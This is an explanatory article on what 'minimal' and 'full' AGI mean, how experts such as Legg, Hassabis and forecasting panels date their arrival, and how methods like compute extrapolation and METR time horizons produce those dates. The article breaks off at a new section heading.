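# When will minimal and full AGI arrive, and how far should expert predictions be trusted?

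## What do "minimal AGI" and "full AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of thinking tasks people can do, whereas a chess engine can do only one. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, who had not seen that paper, suggested the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel for a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he is chief AGI scientist. For more than a decade he has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

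The term "AGI" alone doesn't specify what would have to exist by 2028 for Legg to be right, and Legg takes some of the blame. He meant it as the name of a field of research, but people online began asking when AGI would arrive before anyone had defined what would count. He now often meets people who expect AGI in fifteen or twenty years but mean something else by it, and he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable, and that others think its vagueness suits companies, which can announce great progress toward a goal no one has defined.

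### Legg's three levels

Legg explains what he means by these terms in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He describes a three-level scale.

Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg argues that if the bar were lower, the AI would still fail at things we expect of people, and calling it general would feel premature. He also argues that a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we say that people have general intelligence. He also describes minimal AGI as the point at which an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person.

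Full AGI can do everything human minds have shown they can do, including exceptional feats such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg distinguishes it from minimal AGI because knowing how to build an AI that does what people typically can doesn't mean knowing how to build one that does extraordinary things. Most people can't do what Einstein did, so minimal AGI might not transform the world immediately. Legg sees its arrival as the point in history when machines join the same broad category as human minds.

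Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond full AGI and is far more capable than humans in general. Legg has tried several times to define it precisely and says every attempt had significant problems.

The 2028 date belongs to minimal AGI. Legg expects full AGI some three to six years after it.

AI is not reaching the two levels in order. In December 2025 Legg called current systems uneven, because they spoke some 150 languages but were poor at learning a new job over time and unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. The unevenness has since become more extreme. In September 2026 OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI then used another model, GPT-6 Astra, to formalise and verify it, according to the AGI Society's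 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That is the kind of feat associated with full AGI, yet in the same month Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). AI reaches each of Legg's levels only when it gains the last ability that level requires, and a spectacular result is little guide to how many ordinary abilities are still missing.

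### The two-phase test

Legg has a procedure in mind for deciding whether an AI has reached the minimal level.

In the first phase, testers put together a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, and establish how well people typically do on each. An AI that falls short of that level on any task is not yet AGI by Legg's definition.

If an AI passes the battery, a team of people then gets a month or two, or longer, to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. They may look inside the system and do whatever else they like. If they find even one such task, the AI fails. If they find none after months of searching, Legg would say that AGI is here for most practical purposes.

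The second phase matters more than the first because, with any fixed list, a developer may build a system that does everything on the list and still fails at things almost anybody can do. Fry suggested a rival test to Legg, that an AGI should be able to turn a sum of money into a million dollars. He answered that a trading algorithm might manage that and nothing else. In the second phase, a hostile team can look for failures on tasks that aren't on the list.

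Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, have drafted something close to phase one. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The tasks should stay private, so that no AI has trained on the answers, and an outside party should audit them. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, and each AI gets a profile showing the percentage of the sample it beats on each faculty.

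Much of this was still a plan in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and judged existing benchmarks insufficient for the purpose.

### What the test leaves open

Someone has to choose the tasks and the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult" and takes its ten domains from a different psychological model. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst weaknesses. Legg gives no percentage for "typically", so as soon as the team in phase two found its first candidate, it would have to decide whether a task counts if, say, 60% of adults can do it.

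An AI that qualifies as minimal AGI will not resemble a typical person, whatever the cut-off, so the word "minimal" somewhat understates its abilities. If the bar were the human median on each of ten faculties, and the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass (½ to the power of 10). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but still well short of half.

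Physical work is mostly outside the definition. Legg speaks of cognitive tasks, and he expects robot plumbers to come later, and to become cheaper than human plumbers later still. The boundary is blurry, though, because Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs of their "generation" faculty. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to do plumbing will give a later date than Legg, even if they agree with him about software.

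The rule about failures is stricter than it sounds. An AI that gets each of 3,000 tasks right 99.9% of the time, with errors falling at random, has only about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power 3,000) of getting them all right. This is a practical concern, since Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. A workable test would have to allow retries or tolerate some rate of error, which someone would have to choose.

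Other tests are less strict. Burnell and colleagues score whole faculties, so an AI could score well on memory even if it always fails one memory task. An AI can pass a ten-task test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage by completing eight of the tasks, according to the AGI Society. Legg's strictness is defensible because he wants to detect reliability across the board. But it could delay the verdict for years over one odd gap that nobody cares about.

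It also matters whether a test covers only the model or the software around it too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, in the standard software set-up. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, the AGI Society notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. That seems right, but it means new software around an old model could make AGI arrive sooner.

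### The other targets that forecasts use

By some definitions, AGI already exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2023, together with Peter Norvig, that language models were already general because they did things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and an early chatbot is general but mediocre. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, also separates the two. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too, but neither defined the term.

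Most dated forecasts use one of a few targets. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, defines AGI as having the full range of human abilities. He proposes training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has one question on "weak" AGI and another on a stronger kind. The AI Futures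 Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Target | What it requires | Nearer to minimal or full AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Full, and beyond it on cost and physical work |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Full, and beyond it in the same ways |
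| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Between: few people could do most jobs, but "most" allows gaps |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities, with the 1911 physics test as a check | Full |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | One system passes a short list of set tests, including a conversation test, an exam and a video game | Minimal, and probably below it |
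| Metaculus, stronger AGI | A harder list, including a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car by robot | Minimal, plus some physical skill |
| SAR | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Full in level, but only in AI research |
| TED-AI | The AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Full |

These definitions don't fall on a single scale. An SAR might be hopeless at anything outside research. A TED-AI could in principle fail Legg's test for *minimal* AGI, because the TED-AI definition requires success at only "virtually all" tasks, while Legg's rule allows no gaps. Hassabis's physics test checks for one exceptional feat, so on its own it is open to Legg's complaint about the trading algorithm. It would also be awkward to run, since the testers would have to keep every trace of later physics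 out of the training data.

Even one person's use of "AGI" can change. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika direct the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. According to Constantin, its opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That could mean a typical brain or the best one, and a reader who assumed it meant Legg's minimal AGI might misread a forecast of its arrival by several years.

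### How far the definition moves the date

A date in a forecast usually summarizes a probability distribution, a set of possible dates, each with a probability. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 25% in 2030, 25% in 2035 and 20% in 2060.

- The **mode** is the single likeliest date, here 2028.
- The **median** is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, here 2030 (30% plus 25% makes 55%).
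- The **mean** is the average weighted by probability, here late 2036, because the small chance of 2060 drags it back.

All three describe the same opinion, and a headline may carry any of them. Legg's 2028 is a median.

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For a given milestone, each respondent gave three years, each with a probability that the milestone would be reached by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the full automation of labour.

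That 69-year gap separates two things that ought to be nearly the same. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and the last jobs to be automated, and thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured firms replacing their workers, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe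 the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for its probability by a given year.

When two experts' forecasts are twenty years apart, the first thing to check is whether they are forecasting the same event and answering the same question. Checking this will not always settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, using the same data and the same definition, still often reach very different dates.

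### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is **resolved** once its outcome is known. For example, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain on Saturday resolves on Saturday night. Loose definitions cause the most trouble at this stage, because without a shared test, people may never agree on whether a forecast of "AGI" came true. Metaculus writes out its criteria in great detail for that reason.

**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

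The **Brier score** measures the accuracy of a single forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry. Legg's 50% forecast will score 0.25 whether or not minimal AGI arrives by 2028, so by itself it can do little to help or hurt his reputation.

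## Who predicts AGI by 2028, and who expects it later?

AGI forecasts current in December 2026 range from this year to the second half of the century. Elon Musk has predicted 2026, while the median AI expert on one large panel said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of AGI and partly because they were made at different times. Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward by years in the autumn of 2026, after the big surveys had closed.

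### Where Legg's 2028 came from

Shane Legg formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could use both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Legg thought that during the 2020s developers would be able to train an AI on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening around then, and AGI to follow.

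He had published the date on his blog by 2009. At the end of 2011 he said he was keeping the same prediction, a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

A log-normal distribution has a short early tail and a long late one, so the mode comes first, then the median, then the mean. Legg's curve starts in 2011, with a mode of 14 years and a mean of 17. The median wait is the cube root of 14 × 17², the mode times the square of the mean, or about 15.9 years. That puts even odds at around 2027, a year before the date he usually quotes. The difference probably means little, because he doesn't seem to have meant the curve as an exact statement of his beliefs. In an emailed interview from the same period he gave 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, whereas the log-normal reaches 90% by about 2036.

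Legg has clarified his forecast over the years. In 2011 he wrote of "human level AGI", which could mean the level of a typical person or of the best one. In 2023 he told Patel that he meant the typical level, and repeated his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028. In Google DeepMind's podcast of December 2025 he gave the same odds, this time explicitly for minimal AGI. He also said minimal AGI could take one year or five, and guessed "about two or so". Adding three to six years to 2028 puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. He agreed that full AGI would come within a decade.

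On 25 November 2026, Legg gave a higher estimate, putting the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

"Before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027, but "by 2028" could mean the same date or the end of 2028. Legg seems to have meant the end of 2028, since he joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong. If so, he has raised the probability and also brought the deadline forward by a year. If he had spread his December 2025 estimate of 50% evenly over 2026, 2027 and 2028, only about 33% would have fallen before 2028, and his new 65% is roughly double that. If he meant the end of 2027, he has only moved from 50% to 65%.

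### Hassabis and the five-to-ten-year estimate

Demis Hassabis told the 20VC podcast that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He said his view had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, which would put it in 2030. "I think we're pretty much on track," Hassabis said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

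His public statements have moved around more than that suggests:

- By April 2025 he had predicted AGI within five years, as had the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*.
- In June 2025 he said DeepMind was "dead on track" to create it in five to ten years, Fortune (2025) reported. He gave reporters in London the same range, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*.
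- In May 2026 he broadly expected it around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).
- In June 2026, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. This comes from a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).
- In August 2026 he put the odds at roughly 50% by 2030, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. By then he had given up the chief executive's job to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.
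- In October 2026 he said two to three years.

It is better to compare predicted dates than waiting times, because the wait gets shorter every year even if the predicted date stays the same. The midpoint of Hassabis's range was about the end of 2032 in June 2025 and the spring of 2029 in October 2026. HeSmoved the date more than three and a half years earlier in sixteen months, and over a year of that shift came after June 2026.

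That is a real change, though the exact sequence is unclear. He went from "within five years" to "five to ten" in the first half of 2025, which looks more like loose speaking than a considered revision. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, with some citing longer windows from early 2026. "Two to three years" also has no probability attached, so it can't be compared exactly with the 50% he gave in August.

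Hassabis expects something close to full AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, earlier than Legg does for a similar target. If Legg still expects the same gap between minimal and full AGI, the two co-founders' forecasts now differ by at least a year.

### Amodei, Altman and Musk

According to Kanchwala, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Such an AI would be more capable than a typical person, but "almost all tasks" allows gaps that Legg's test would not. The forecast is nearly two years old and predates most of the evidence the other forecasters here used.

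Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave no year in his most recent statement. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. Sanders points out that it has no agreed threshold or set date. This would make Altman's forecast difficult to disprove. Altman also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly.

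Musk was much more definite. "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026," he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in December 2025, as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. He was also confident that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. A few weeks of 2026 remain. Leading figures in the industry already disagree about whether AGI is here, so people will be able to argue either that he was right or that he was wrong.

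### The forecasters who moved toward 2027

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Several forecasters then revised their dates.

The AI Futures Project made the largest published revision, after its dates had moved both later and earlier over a year and a half. When it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a median of late 2029 for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so valuable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland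 and Halstead, 2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

Less than three months later, all the group's forecasters thought an SAR would likely arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the revision. They estimate from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The revision was therefore large both because the old model failed and because the new evidence was strong.

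Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave lower odds for a more demanding target. In an interview on 16 November, he said there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

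Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thinks AI that matches the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He repeated the 2030 date eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), after readers sent him criticisms.

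The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gives an SAR in 2027 a probability under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He also complains that many people were only catching up, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their internal pace for months, and he doesn't see why people needed a METR report to believe them.

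The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

### Who expects it later

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

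Its definition of AGI is demanding. The AI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The question was also indirect, because panellists had to say when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system existed.

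The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts put a 20% chance on it not doing so. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% to account for this gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may not come from the same people.

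The published highlights don't say when the public expects AGI, but answers to a related question suggest that the public expects slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

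For AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues survey a much larger group of published AI researchers. Their forecasts had already moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 2164 to 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes one of the more carefully argued cases against a 2027 date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. Other sceptics object mainly to how people reason about self-improving AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert,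 2026) that the competitive culture around the San Francisco labs amplifies every alarm about AI.

### The forecasts side by side

| Who, and when | Target | Date or probability | Previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2025 | AGI, undefined | 2026 | – |
| Musk, December 2025 | AI exceeds all humans combined | By 2030 | – |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (early 2027 to early 2028) | – |
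| Altman, December 2026 | The singularity, undefined | "On the eve"; no year | AGI within five years (by April 2025) |
| Legg, 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | 50% by 2028 (December 2025) |
| Legg, December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI | – |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) | About 50% by 2030 (August 2026) |
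| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | – |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | – |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | At least "the better part of a decade" (early 2026) |
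| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | 2031 |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens | – |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | – |
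| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 2060 (2022) |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 2164 (2022) |

### How much disagreement is left after matching definitions

Legg is the only person in the table who gives a dated forecast for minimal AGI under that name, so his 65% can't be compared directly with the other forecasts. Most of the others predict when AI will equal or beat the best human experts in all areas.

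For that target, the forecasts of people who followed the autumn's news closely are not very far apart. Christiano gives a one in three chance by mid-November 2027. If the monthly chance stayed the same, that would rise to about 37% by the end of 2027, near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for TED-AI, and his target is, if anything, harder. Erdil gives about 20% by the end of 2028, while Kokotajlo gives over 50% for the same event by the same date.

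Erdil and Kokotajlo largely agree that their main disagreement is whether AI that improves AI research can set off a feedback loop that yields about ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely over the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. According to Patel, both accept that this isn't a huge difference and that the world needs a plan in either case.

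Erdil expects full automation in about 14 years, but he also sees a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass any human expert in about two years. Headlines that quote only one of these forecasts could give opposite impressions of his views.

The gap between these individuals and the surveys is much wider. Erdil argues the sceptical side, yet he gives AGI about the same probability of arriving by the end of 2028 as the median LEAP expert gives it by 2039. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. LEAP's definition adds tests of cost, availability and agreement among the panel, which all push the date later, but it requires only the ability of a 90th-percentile professional, a lower level than Erdil's definition requires.

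Timing probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. LEAP's panellists answered in the spring, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report, and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered in 2023. People who publish forecasts about AI may also be unusually ready to believe in fast progress, or panellists who consider the question only occasionally may be slow to take in new evidence. The numbers alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. A new LEAP wave with the same question would help by showing how far the experts change their forecasts after seeing the evidence the others had.

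### Which forecasts assume that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Christiano's one-in-three chance applies only if development doesn't slow, and Mowshowitz says his timelines would lengthen if the labs or governments limited the pace. The AI Impacts question about HLMI excluded major disruption to science, and Legg's 2011 forecast excluded catastrophes such as nuclear war. Kanchwala and 澎湃新闻 report Hassabis's forecast of two to three years without any such condition.

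A slowdown is a serious possibility. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. On the December podcast, Altman said that limits would also be necessary on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would mean that the condition in their own forecast is not met.

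Converting a conditional forecast into an overall one requires a guess about how likely a slowdown is and how much it would matter. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If a slowdown happens and TED-AI doesn't arrive before 2028, that would be only weak evidence against the 50% forecast.

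## How do forecasters arrive at a date?

Forecasters get dates for AGI in four main ways. They extrapolate computing power, ask experts, extrapolate the length of the tasks that AIs can complete, or model how AI speeds up AI research. Legg got his 2028 date by extrapolating computing power. The 2027 dates that appeared in November 2026 came mostly from estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

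### Extrapolating computing power

A forecaster estimates how much computing power an AI would need to match a person, works out how fast the available power is growing, and calculates the year when there will be enough. Legg used a loose version of this method, with the data a person takes in over a lifetime as the benchmark.

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power AGI will require, but the faster computing power grows, the less an error in that estimate changes the forecast date. If computing power grows fourfold every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about five years, compared with about 20 years if computing power doubles every two years.

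The weakest assumption is that someone will find the right algorithms soon after the hardware can run them. Legg expects this because such algorithms would be worth looking for, which is plausible but doesn't show how long the search will take. The method also can't show which ability needed for minimal AGI will come last, and minimal AGI can't arrive before that ability does.

### Asking experts

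Surveys combine many experts' answers into a single curve or median. Their weakest assumption is that the experts know something useful about the date. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares, such as those that come from not knowing what is happening inside the leading labs. A change of wording can move the median date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years, so many respondents probably had no firm date in mind.

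The more mathematical methods also involve expert judgement. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project used the same model to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, but each chose some inputs and decided how much weight to give each way of running the model. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

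### Extrapolating time horizons

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
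2. Each AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is found in the same way.
4. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and calculates how long they take to double.

A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the AI's chance of solving a particular one can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed about a third.

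Estimates of the doubling time have shortened. METR's original figure was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

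### A worked example

A forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time and a threshold to turn a horizon into a date. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon.

Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. If the threshold is one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 667-fold, or about 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach the threshold in 37.5 months, in mid-2029.

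Other thresholds and doubling times give quite different dates:

| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

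The measurements can't be used to tell which row corresponds to AGI, yet requiring a horizon of ten years instead of a week delays the date by three years at the faster pace and by more than five at the slower one. Lifland and colleagues call this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method. They say it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

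The table also assumes a constant doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers could then no longer expand this training as quickly by moving money from elsewhere. If the doubling time were four months until the end of 2026 and seven months afterwards, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2031.

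Growth could also be faster than exponential. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and the same may be true of AI. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months. The AI would then reach a horizon of one working year in May 2028, 13 months earlier than in the table. The horizon would become infinite by August 2029, because infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1). The choice of threshold would also matter less, because the AI would go from a working month to ten working years in about 11 months, compared with 28 months under steady four-month doubling.

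METR tested this kind of curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better, though growth could still accelerate later. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where growth will level off.

### How accurate are the horizons?

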